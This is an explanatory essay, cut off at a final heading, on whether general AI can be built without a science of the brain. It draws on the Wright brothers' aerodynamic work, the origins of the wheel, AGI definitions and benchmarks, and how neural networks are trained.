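# Building general AI without understanding the brain: historical precedents and a long coexistence with people

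## What does it mean to build intelligence without understanding it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work for which people use their minds, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Nobody can yet fully explain how the human brain does these things. The first aeroplane builders succeeded even though much about how birds fly was a mystery to them. Some people similarly expect engineers to build a machine with the full range of human mental abilities well before anyone has a science of the brain. They think people would then live beside such machines for a long time, because building them would not by itself provide a way to copy human minds into computers or greatly improve those minds.

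### How high is the bar?

General AI, which most sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at or above human level. "Nearly all" and "human level" are vague, and people who use the term interpret them very differently.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

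Anyone arguing the point from test scores would probably start with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

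The claim covers only performance on the benchmark, whose games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

For comparison, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system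 exists and, if they do, put the year at 2050. (The Institute collected these answers in April and May 2026, months before Astra.) A footnote in the same post words the definition slightly differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard of human performance but is less specific about the tasks.

A system could finish every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still fall far short of the Institute's bar. That bar covers every desk occupation, so a system's weakest area determines whether it passes, and Astra's abilities are uneven. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

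Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. Musser (2026) separates the two in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models (programs that produce text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges systems mainly by breadth, and in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig he argued that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, who was doing research under the name AGI before companies adopted the term, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

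Spectacular results have not settled the question either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, often called the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot drive a car anywhere unaided, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports the exchange. A definition that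 covers only mental work excludes what robots do, but it is less clear whether it excludes driving.

The bar chosen for general AI also determines when the coexistence period starts, meaning the time when general AI exists and people remain biologically much as they are now. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the period had begun by 2023. Under the Institute's definition, its median expert would put the start around mid-century.

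### Three separate things to understand

"Building without understanding" can mean at least three different things, and a builder can lack one kind of understanding while having plenty of another.

One kind of understanding is of the natural example, the living thing that already does what the machine is meant to do. For flight this is the bird, which people still don't fully understand. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo quotes a history of ornithopters (aircraft with flapping wings) on the lack of any comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping, though airlines operate without one. For intelligence the natural example is the brain, and Bergmann and Downie (2024) note in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that a true software copy of it would take more knowledge of its workings than anyone has.

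Another is a theory of the function, which explains how anything could do the task. Aerodynamics is such a theory for flight, and it covers birds, gliders and airliners. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the classic statement of the idea in his book *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register. The register adds prices because addition meets the conditions we expect a bill to satisfy. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so we can fully explain what the register does, and why, without knowing how it works inside.

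The register could add by many different methods and be made of many different materials. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses. He also describes two algorithms that he and Tomaso Poggio wrote for stereo vision, the matching of the images from two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like their later algorithm, not their earlier one. Their theory of what the algorithms had to compute did not change.

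Nobody has a list of conditions for intelligence like the four for the cash register. Bergmann and Downie cite the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. But an engineer can calculate little from a definition like that, whereas aerodynamics lets an engineer calculate how much lift a wing will produce. The AGI Society states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and lists proposals that range from Alan Turing's imitation game to making coffee. People probably disagree about what should count as AGI in part because there is no theory of intelligence to settle it.

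In a well-known remark quoted by Pillow (2024), Marr also said that neurons alone can no more explain how we perceive things than feathers alone can explain how a bird flies. In the version given by the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*, he adds that feathers and wing shapes make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. Marr was writing about how to explain vision, so although the remark may appeal to people who think AI can do without neuroscience, it doesn't settle whether one can build something before having the theory that explains it.

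The remaining kind of understanding is knowing why a particular finished machine, such as an aircraft or a trained program, behaves as it does. An aircraft company may understand aerodynamics and have drawings of every part, yet still need test flights to find out why a new model shudders at a certain speed. AI developers understand even less about their finished systems, because the way they make them produces no drawings of the parts that matter. Interpretability research tries to fill this gap by explaining what happens inside a trained neural network.

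### How training replaces design

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on the result. In a common version it passes on zero whenever the sum is negative:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here $b$ is one more adjustable number. The output of some units is the input of others, and a large network has many billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the untrained program produces rubbish.

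For a large language model, the basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. Take the words "The capital of France is". The program gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one. (Real systems use fragments of words, which changes nothing here.) Suppose it gives "Paris" 2%. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so the error $L$ is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. Calculus then yields, for each weight separately, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. The training software shifts every weight a tiny distance in the direction that reduces the error:

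$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. After the shift, "Paris" might get 3%, for an error of about 3.5. The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually add further rounds that reward whole answers, such as those that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

The engineers choose the number of units and how they connect, the training texts, how to measure the error, and how large the weight adjustments are. They do not choose the weights themselves, and nobody writes a rule about France. Whatever the program does to get "Paris" right is spread over billions of weights set by the training procedure, and engineers cannot learn what that is just by reading the numbers.

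In this way, a narrow training task can produce broad abilities that no one designed. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's account, regards it as a special task. Astra's notes from the ARC-AGI-3 games are a small example. ARC Prize found that the model tracked objects, coordinates and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand it invented while playing. The testers could read those notes but not the reasoning state that the software preserved between requests, which the 99.9% score depended on.

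Training lets engineers build AI without designing its inner workings, but AI still owes something to the brain. Bergmann and Downie point out that the wish to replicate the brain led to the first artificial neural networks, although many of the most capable current models arrange their units in a way that does not strictly follow any brain structure.

### The argument in five steps

The whole case for a long coexistence runs as follows.

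1. People can build a machine that does a job without understanding the natural example.
2. Intelligence is one of the jobs for which this is true.
3. General AI may therefore arrive before a science of the brain.
4. Emulated or greatly enhanced human minds would then lag behind general AI.
5. People and general AI would therefore coexist for a long time.

Each step can fail separately. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that they all hold is about 33%. If a step fails, the conclusion loses some support but could still be true. For example, even if building general AI requires neuroscience, people might still live alongside it for centuries.

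Even if human minds stay as they are, people and general AI might not coexist for long, because governments might ban general AI or people might not survive it. A prediction of "long" coexistence also needs a number of years, since ten years and two hundred years would call for quite different preparations.

The claim that emulation and enhancement would lag behind AI needs separate support, because it assumes that engineers need brain science to improve minds but not to build AI. This assumption is reasonable for emulation. Brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would, so engineers cannot substitute an easier design. Someone has to measure that brain and know which details matter, and a diagram of its connections may not be enough. Kokotajlo reports a friend's worry that supporting cells, chemistry inside the neurons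 and the various signalling substances may matter too. The assumption is less certain for enhancement. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they work, and someone might similarly stumble on a way to sharpen minds without understanding it.

General AI could also close the gap itself by doing the neuroscience. It is hard to say how fast, partly because of how general AI is defined. A system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could do a neuroscientist's desk work, but the definition doesn't require it to be able to slice and scan a brain.

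The middle step, that general AI may come before a science of the brain, could fail if AI progress stalled long enough for neuroscience to produce that science first. If we use the least demanding definition of general AI, it has already come first.

Intelligence might also be an exception to whatever rule flight suggests. In 2021, Kokotajlo set a fair standard for arguing this. Besides naming a property of brains that machines lack, one has to argue that general AI needs it and that engineers will not find a way to supply it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. He thinks good arguments of this form are possible, for instance about how little data people need to learn, though the one he sketched did not persuade him.

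The rest of the argument depends on a historical claim, but Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a proper survey of cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms*, an essay that likens planes to birds and AI to brains, interprets the same history the opposite way, since the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. The word "understanding" is also ambiguous, because it can mean understanding birds or understanding flight. If the builders knew little about birds but a good deal about air, they still had a theory of flight, and AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence.

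## What did the first aeroplane builders know about birds and air?

On 17 December 1903, on a beach in North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first successful powered flights with a pilot on board. They had watched birds closely but had not found out for certain what keeps a soaring bird up. They knew much more about air, because they had a formula for the lift of a wing and had spent the autumn of 1901 measuring the numbers that go into it. They built their aeroplane without the theory that explains those numbers, which was only just appearing.

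### Fixed wings before the Wrights

A bird's flapping wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, and many early inventors tried to build wings that did the same. In 1799 George Cayley, an English baronet, sketched a machine with a fixed curved wing and a tail, and he later argued in a series of papers that lift and thrust must be produced separately. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls this idea revolutionary for its time and credits Cayley with turning attention from imitating birds to fixed-wing aircraft. Cayley chose his wing shape from tests on a whirling arm, a rotating beam that carries a small wing through the air. He had no equations for the motion of an aircraft, so he could not calculate a design.

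Otto Lilienthal, a German mechanical engineer, made the first systematic measurements of lift and drag for a variety of wing shapes. He published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889, then built gliders and flew them from hills, balancing by swinging his body. He made about two thousand flights before a crash killed him in 1896. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a lecture to a society of engineers, Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent about five hours in the air over five years. Wright nevertheless thought Lilienthal had probably contributed more to solving the problem of flight than anyone else.

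In the same lecture Wilbur divided the problem into building the wings, powering the machine, and balancing and steering it. He considered the first two partly solved. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, concentrated on power. In May 1896 his unmanned, steam-driven model flew more than half a mile over the Potomac River. The US War Department then paid for a full-sized version, whose petrol engine gave about 50 horsepower, roughly four times as much as the Wrights' engine. It fell into the river on both its trials, on 7 October and 8 December 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. Its pilot, Charles Manly, had never practised in a glider. He also ran the experiments and wrote the part of Langley and Manly's *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight*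 that covers 1897 to 1903. Both crashes happened at launch, so the machine never flew for long enough to test the steering, and its failure doesn't prove Wilbur's point about balance. Langley blamed the launching gear, and later critics blamed a weak frame.

### What Wilbur took from birds

Wilbur thought that swinging the pilot's body was too weak a way to balance. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter he wrote that May to an American engineer who had built gliders, describes how he had watched gusts tip buzzards over. He believed that the birds righted themselves by twisting the tips of their wings. If the rear edge of one wing tip goes up and the other goes down, the wind pushes the two wings in opposite directions, and the bird rolls about the line from its head to its tail. The Wrights' machines did the same with wires that twisted the wings, a method that engineers call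 wing warping. Wilbur had already tested it successfully on a five-foot kite in August 1899.

A Library of Congress page, *The Wrights*, instead traces the idea to Wilbur absent-mindedly twisting the box from a bicycle tube. The two stories are compatible. Wilbur could have learned from a buzzard that twisting the wing tips restores balance, but not how to twist two stacked wings braced with struts and wires without making them floppy. He could have learned that from the box, and in his letter he tells Chanute to make a square cardboard tube and try it.

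Wilbur Wright never established that buzzards balance by twisting their wings. He mentions that they also seem to draw in one wing, and says only that he is inclined to think twisting is the more usual method. This made no difference for the aeroplane, because he had shown that twisting the wings could control a kite, which would have been true even if he had misread the birds.

Wilbur's notes from about September 1900, *Observations on Soaring* (1900), use birds in another way, to compare rival designs. Buzzards hold their wings in a shallow V, while hawks and eagles hold theirs level. Wilbur noted that the buzzards had more trouble keeping their balance in strong winds, and concluded that the V is an advantage only in still air. Cayley had favoured the V because it makes an aircraft return to level by itself.

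In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that what sustains soaring birds "is not definitely known", though he was almost certain that it was rising air. He also thought that watching birds taught less than flying did. He told an audience of engineers that anyone who really wished to learn "must mount a machine and become acquainted with its tricks by actual trial".

### The lift of the 1901 glider

To decide how large to make a wing, the brothers used a formula from the existing literature:

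$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

Here $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ is the wing's area in square feet, and $V$ is the speed of the air past it in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, $k$, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, $C$, is the wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. $C$ depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The Wrights took $C$ from Lilienthal's table.

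John Smeaton was an 18th-century English engineer. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that other people worked out the usual value of $k$, 0.005, from his data. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. NASA explains that the force on a flat plate is hard to measure because both the flow past the plate and the measurement of very low speeds are unsteady. The Wrights used 0.005 because Lilienthal had.

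Wilbur expected the 1901 glider to carry a pilot in a wind of 17 miles per hour at an angle of 3 degrees, for which Lilienthal's table gave a $C$ of 0.545. He put the area at 308 square feet. A letter headed *Dayton, August 29, 1901* shows that this included 18 square feet of front rudder as well as 290 of wing. With the inherited coefficient, the lift should have been

$$0.005 \times 308 \times 17^2 \times 0.545 \approx 243 \text{ pounds.}$$

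The glider and pilot together weighed 240 pounds, so the design looked just sufficient. From their flight data the brothers later decided that $k$ was closer to 0.0033. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. With their corrected figure the result is

$$0.0033 \times 308 \times 17^2 \times 0.545 \approx 160 \text{ pounds,}$$

which is enough for the glider, at about 100 pounds, but not for a man as well.

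In practice the glider did even worse. At 3 degrees a 17-mile wind would not hold up the empty machine, and Wilbur put the real lift at scarcely one-third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds. Smeaton's coefficient therefore accounts for only part of the error. Wilbur also believed that his wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, which matters a good deal because the formula squares the speed. And his own early tests suggested that Lilienthal's $C$ for 3 degrees was nearly 50% too large. Putting these corrections in one after another gives:

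| Figures used | $k$ | Wind (mph) | $C$ | Lift (pounds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 0.005 | 17 | 0.545 | 243 |
| Corrected $k$ | 0.0033 | 17 | 0.545 | 160 |
| Corrected wind speed as well | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.545 | 121 |
| Lower $C$ as well | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.363 | 81 |

The last row agrees with the real lift better than it should. At the time of the lecture, Wilbur would say only that 0.005 was at least 20% too high, and the table leaves out his view that stacking two wings also reduced the lift somewhat. But the arithmetic shows how three moderate errors can multiply into a large one.

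### Measuring wings instead of trusting tables

Back home in Ohio, the brothers mounted a spare bicycle wheel flat on the front of a bicycle, free to turn. They attached a small curved wing and a flat plate to opposite sides of the wheel, then rode the bicycle to create a wind. Lilienthal's table predicted the angles at which the wing and plate would balance, keeping the wheel still. According to NASA's *1901 Aircraft Interactive*, the wing had to sit at an angle far from the predicted one to balance the plate.

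A letter headed *Dayton, October 6, 1901* reports that a curved surface tilted at 4.75 degrees balanced a flat one at 9.5 degrees, where the accepted tables called for more than 24. The letter does not attribute the whole difference to Lilienthal, because the formula for the flat surface held only for squares and the one tested was a narrow rectangle.

The bicycle was too crude for precise measurements, so they built a wind tunnel, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They took a month to get the air flowing smoothly. Over the next two months they tested more than 200 small wings and studied about fifty arrangements in detail. One of the balances compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. Since that force is $kSV^2$, dividing the lift by it leaves only $C$. The brothers could therefore measure $C$ without knowing $k$ or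 the exact speed of the air, the two numbers that had helped make the earlier calculation wrong.

The Wright brothers concluded that Lilienthal's table was correct for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines. The mistake had been to apply it to long rectangular wings. Their 1902 glider had nearly the same wing area as the 1901 machine, but its wings measured 32 feet by 5 instead of 22 feet by 7. NASA's *Unpowered Aircraft* reports that this change in shape reduced drag and gave longer glides.

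Balance gave the Wrights as much trouble as lift. The wind's push on a wing acts as if at a single point, the centre of pressure, and a glider tips unless that point lies at its centre of gravity. The Wrights had assumed that the centre of pressure always moves forward as the wing's angle to the wind gets smaller, and they had put a control surface in front to counteract the movement. The 1901 glider was so hard to control that the pilot needed the full power of this surface to stay level. Two companions in camp had warned them that on a deeply curved wing the movement reverses at small angles. The brothers did not believe it, so they tested the upper wing alone as a kite. It pulled upward on its cord in a light wind but downward in a strong wind, which held it at a smaller angle. The downward pull meant that the centre of pressure had moved behind the centre of gravity. They flattened the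 curve of the glider's wings with extra bracing and regained control.

### The theory that came later

In 1902 the German mathematician Martin Kutta published a paper on the lift of curved wings, and by 1906 the Russian Nikolai Zhukovsky had published the general result. For an idealised wing of unlimited length, in air without friction, the lift on each unit of length is

$$L' = \rho V \Gamma$$

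where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the speed, and $\Gamma$ the circulation, which measures how strongly the air tends to flow around the wing, faster above than below. If the air leaves the rear edge smoothly, this condition fixes the value of $\Gamma$, and the lift follows from the wing's shape. Culick notes that Lilienthal had stressed the importance of smooth flow at the rear edge, and that this contributed to Kutta's first paper. So the glider builder helped the theorist, rather than the other way round.

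Ludwig Prandtl added friction in 1904 with his theory of the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface. When this layer breaks away from the wing, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In 1918 and 1919 he published his theory of wings of finite length, which explains why the long, narrow wings of 1902 did better. Air curls around the tips of a wing, and this creates a drag that comes with the lift. For a single wing of ideal outline, the coefficient of this drag is

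$$C_{D,i} = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

where $C_L$ is the modern lift coefficient and $A$, for a rectangular wing, is the length divided by the width. Between the 1901 and 1902 gliders $A$ went from about 3.1 to 6.4, so at the same lift coefficient this part of the drag would fall by roughly half. (The gliders had two wings each, which changes the amount but not the direction.) The Wrights had found the benefit with a home-made tunnel some sixteen years before Prandtl's explanation.

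Flapping flight took far longer to explain. In 1979 Jeremy Rayner published a theory of the swirling wake behind a flapping bird. In 1996 Charles Ellington and colleagues showed that a hawkmoth gets extra lift from a spiral of air that forms along the front edge of its wing. Ordinary calculations for a steadily moving wing leave out this effect.

### What the Wrights understood

The first aeroplane builders knew very little about how birds fly. Wilbur Wright got a good idea about balance from birds, and some evidence about wing position. He wasn't sure how soaring works, and he didn't need to know how flapping works.

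They had only a partial theory of lift. They knew from the formula how lift changes with area and speed, and from their tunnel tests which shapes lift well. They could predict the lift of a wing similar to those they had tested, but not reliably that of a very different wing. Nor could they derive lift from the behaviour of air, as Kutta could in simple cases.

The Wrights understood some things about their own machines well and others badly. Culick points out that they never wrote down equations for an aircraft's rotation, so they could not calculate whether a design would be stable. Their aircraft pitched up and down, and in 1904 they tried to cure this by moving the engine backwards, which also moved the centre of gravity backwards. One flight showed that this was the wrong direction, and a second confirmed it. Afterwards they carried as much as 70 pounds of ballast in front. The simple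 argument that shows why weight in front helps came more than thirty years later. Some measurements were made later still. About a century after the 1901 glider flew, Ash, Britcher and colleagues tested a reproduction in a full-scale wind tunnel to find its lift, its drag and the strength of its controls.

The Wrights built without a science of birds or a finished science of flight, but with a fairly good set of measured rules. AI developers also have measured rules, such as curves that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training text. These curves are closer to the Wrights' tables than to Kutta's theory, but they are probably less useful than the tables. The Wrights could use their tables to work out lift, which a pilot needs, whereas developers can't tell from a lower prediction error which jobs the program will be able to do.

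### The flight analogy in AI

AI researchers began comparing their work with flight soon after the field began. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation made the comparison in a 1960 paper on attitudes toward intelligent machines. He attributed successful flight to an understanding of lift, though an imperfect one, which fits the history well. Maurice Wilkes, who had led the building of one of the first stored-program computers, argued in his 1967 Turing lecture that engineers who look to animals for inspiration have usually been misled, and he gave flapping flying machines as his example.

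Hayes and Ford give the fullest version of the flight analogy in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They wanted AI to give up the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. The equivalent test for flight would require a machine that an observer could not tell from a bird, and no aircraft would pass it. They think imitation was sensible when people knew almost nothing about how birds fly, because copying as much as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered. But in their account, progress came when engineers gave up imitation, set clear functional goals and met them by any available means. In their analogy, the study of natural flight corresponds to psychology, aeronautical engineering to AI, and aerodynamics to computer science.

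This account overstates the break with birds. Hayes and Ford themselves say that Lilienthal modelled his wings and tails on bird anatomy (though they date his gliders about a decade too early). Wilbur ranked Lilienthal's contribution above everyone else's. Hayes and Ford also list sideways balance among the problems the Wrights solved with unnatural devices, but Wilbur told Chanute he got the principle from buzzards.

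The comparison between computer science and aerodynamics is weaker still. Computer scientists can use the theory of computation to prove that no program could solve a certain problem, or that a certain method will take too many steps. They can't use it to calculate how capable a network will be after training, whereas the Wrights could calculate lift in pounds even with the faulty formula of 1900.

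*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) argues for more AI research based on neuroscience. It disputes the common refrain that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, replying that the pioneers of aviation did study birds and that some engineers still do. This is true, and it refutes the claim that nature had nothing to teach. It is weaker evidence against the claim that engineers can manage without understanding the natural example, since Wilbur Wright borrowed one trick from buzzards and could test it without knowing how they fly.

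Their better reply is that aviation never aimed at "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. Aircraft designers could choose the parts of flight that people wanted, such as speed, range and cargo, and ignore the rest. If they had needed a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would have had good reason to study how birds do it. Hayes and Ford also doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch, but they treat this as a reason to choose a different goal. Anyone who predicts *general* AI has already chosen the goal, and a builder cannot leave out the difficult parts and still claim to have reached it.

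Even so, a machine might match everything a brain can do while working quite differently inside. Zador and colleagues are also thinking largely of physical skills like those of animals, many of which fall outside a definition of general AI limited to mental work. Their reply makes it more likely that brains hold something useful for AI, but it doesn't show that AI researchers have to wait for neuroscientists to find it.

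George (2017) uses a comic strip to make a different objection in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*. A flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds sets a measurable objective for flight, works towards it, and ends up with a catapult. The catapult sends things through the air and may be better than flying for some purposes. George also claims that people learned from watching eagles soar that flight doesn't require flapping. He gives no historical evidence, but Wilbur's letter to Chanute provides a little support, since Wilbur cites the buzzard as proof that flight can partly do without a motor.

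George warns against choosing the wrong measure of success. His example from AI is a program that played the video game Breakout at a supposedly human level, but whose performance collapsed after changes as small as a different screen brightness. Current systems are far broader than that early program, but his warning still applies to them because mastering the games of ARC-AGI-3 is very different from doing office work.

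### What survives of the precedent

Flight supports the first step of the argument for a long coexistence, which is that people can build a machine for a job without understanding the living thing that already does it. It doesn't support the more extreme claim that builders can ignore nature altogether. The Wrights also didn't rely on guesswork, since they measured the air more carefully than anyone before them.

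Whether AI can follow the same route depends on whether training can replace that measuring. There is good reason to think it might, because the Wrights had to make each small wing by hand, test it and decide what to try next, while training corrects a network automatically, as if the wind tunnel also reshaped the wing. AI developers could therefore succeed with even less theory than the Wrights had.

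But the tunnel measured lift, which a flying machine needed. When the 1901 glider produced a third of the expected lift, the brothers knew that they had failed, by how much, and which numbers to suspect. Training improves whatever its designers measure, such as next-word prediction or scores on a set of tasks. If general ability reliably comes with those scores, the precedent of flight is a good guide. If it doesn't, developers could keep improving the scores for years while building the equivalent of George's catapult, and they have no agreed way to measure whether they are doing so.

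## What do the wheel and other inventions add to the case?

People were using wheeled vehicles some 5,000 years before anyone published a law of friction, so the wheel is a better test than the aeroplane of how far people can get without a theory of the function. Unlike the aeroplane, it can't show that builders may ignore the natural example, because there was hardly one; no animal had wheels for them to copy.

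### The first wheels

The oldest firm evidence of wheeled vehicles comes from northern and central Europe. *The Neolithic burial sequence at Flintbek LA 3, north Germany* (Mischka, 2011) lists a pot from Bronocice in Poland with a drawing of a wagon. A cattle bone from the site dates the pot to between 3631 and 3380 BC. Eighteen radiocarbon dates put the cart tracks at Flintbek between 3423 and 3390 BC. According to Atlas of Innovations' *Wheeled Vehicles*, wagons had spread across much of western Eurasia by about 3500 BC, so they were probably invented somewhat earlier, but the older finds are hard to date and interpret.

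Nobody knows who invented the wheel. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) favours copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. Its main evidence is more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons. Other scholars doubt that miners were the inventors. The anthropologist David Anthony said, in a discussion reported in *Why Reinvent the Wheel?* (Chandler, 2017), that he knew of no tunnel mines suited to ore carts until about 1300 BC, and that the early copper mines of south-eastern Europe had closed centuries before 3600 BC.

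How the wheel was invented matters more to the argument about AI than where. Alacoque and colleagues propose that it developed from rollers, loose logs placed under a heavy load. A roller drops out behind the load, and someone has to carry it round to the front. If the rollers sit in sockets under the load, they travel with it. The sockets bring back friction, but the builders can smooth and grease them, which they can't do to the ground. Grooves in the roller keep the grease in place. If the grooves widen until they meet in the middle, the roller becomes a thin axle with a disc at each end. This is a wheelset, in which the wheels and axle turn as one piece, and wheels that turn separately came last.

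The researchers derived the force needed to push such a cart:

$$P = \frac{\mu\, r}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2(1-r^2)}}\; m g$$

Here $mg$ is the weight of the cart without its wheels, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between cart and axle, and $r$ is the radius of the axle divided by that of the wheel. For a 100-kilogram cart and a coefficient of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the push needed with plain rollers ($r=1$) equals the weight of 30 kilograms. The push falls to about 14.5 kilograms when the axle is half as thick as the wheel, and to about 3 when it is one-tenth as thick. Every bit of wood a carpenter takes off the middle of a roller makes the cart easier to push, until the axle is too thin to carry the load.

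They then gave a computer program a solid roller and had it reduce both the pushing force and the bending of the wood. After 776 small changes it arrived at a wheelset. This shows that small improvements can turn a roller into a wheelset, but it is weak evidence that the wheel was invented that way. The researchers started from the finished wheel and looked for a starting point and a goal that would lead to it. They also restricted the program to shapes that a lathe can make, so every design was round from the start. They concede that no direct evidence of rollers survives from the Carpathians. According to Chandler, Bulliet himself had earlier argued that the wheel had nothing to do with log rollers.

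The inventors of the wheel did have other rotating tools to learn from. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* discusses the small pierced weights that people put on a stick to keep it turning while they spun thread. If whorls are that old, people were using discs on rods more than 6,000 years before they had carts.

The theory came much later. The pushing formula relies on the rule that friction is proportional to load, which Leonardo da Vinci wrote in his notebooks in the 1490s and Guillaume Amontons published in 1699. Osborne Reynolds offered an explanation of rolling resistance in 1876. Even without these theories, a wheelwright understood his product fairly well, because he could see where an axle was wearing and feel when it needed grease. AI developers can't inspect their networks this way.

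### Why animals don't have wheels

A wheel has to be able to keep turning in the same direction, so nothing can permanently connect it to the body. Blood vessels and nerves could not cross the gap between the wheel and the body, and a muscle, which pulls between two parts, could not drive the wheel directly. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that wheels would work well but that animals' inherited structure prevents them from growing any. Each stage in a wheel's evolution would also have to be useful, and a partly formed wheel probably wouldn't be.

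In his 1983 paper *Why the Wheels Won't Go*, the anatomist Michael LaBarbera gave terrain a larger role in explaining why animals lack wheels. Wheels lose energy on soft surfaces, turn awkwardly in tight spaces and get stuck on obstacles. Rolling resistance on sand can be ten to fifteen times that on concrete. If LaBarbera is right, the lack of wheels in animals is less of a shortcoming of evolution than it seems, because much of the wheel's value depends on roads.

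Bacteria are the exception. Many of them swim with a flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped tail driven by a rotating motor at its base. Nature has therefore produced a rotating drive, although no large animal moves on wheels. The flagellum avoids the supply problem because a bacterium is so small that materials can reach its parts without blood vessels. It is also closer to a ship's propeller than to a cartwheel. The flagellum did not help the first wheelwrights, because biologists did not establish until the 1970s that it rotates.

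Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, uses these cases to compare how hard things are to evolve and to engineer. Flight evolved four times, yet engineers do better by designing aeroplanes directly. The wheel is simple to design, but it evolved only once. Human-like intelligence also evolved only once, and it isn't simple to design, so Hannun leaves open which route to it is easier. The wheel shows that something can be rare in nature and still easy for people to make. But it may seem simple only in hindsight, since people had spindle whorls long before they had carts.

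### Where the wheel lost

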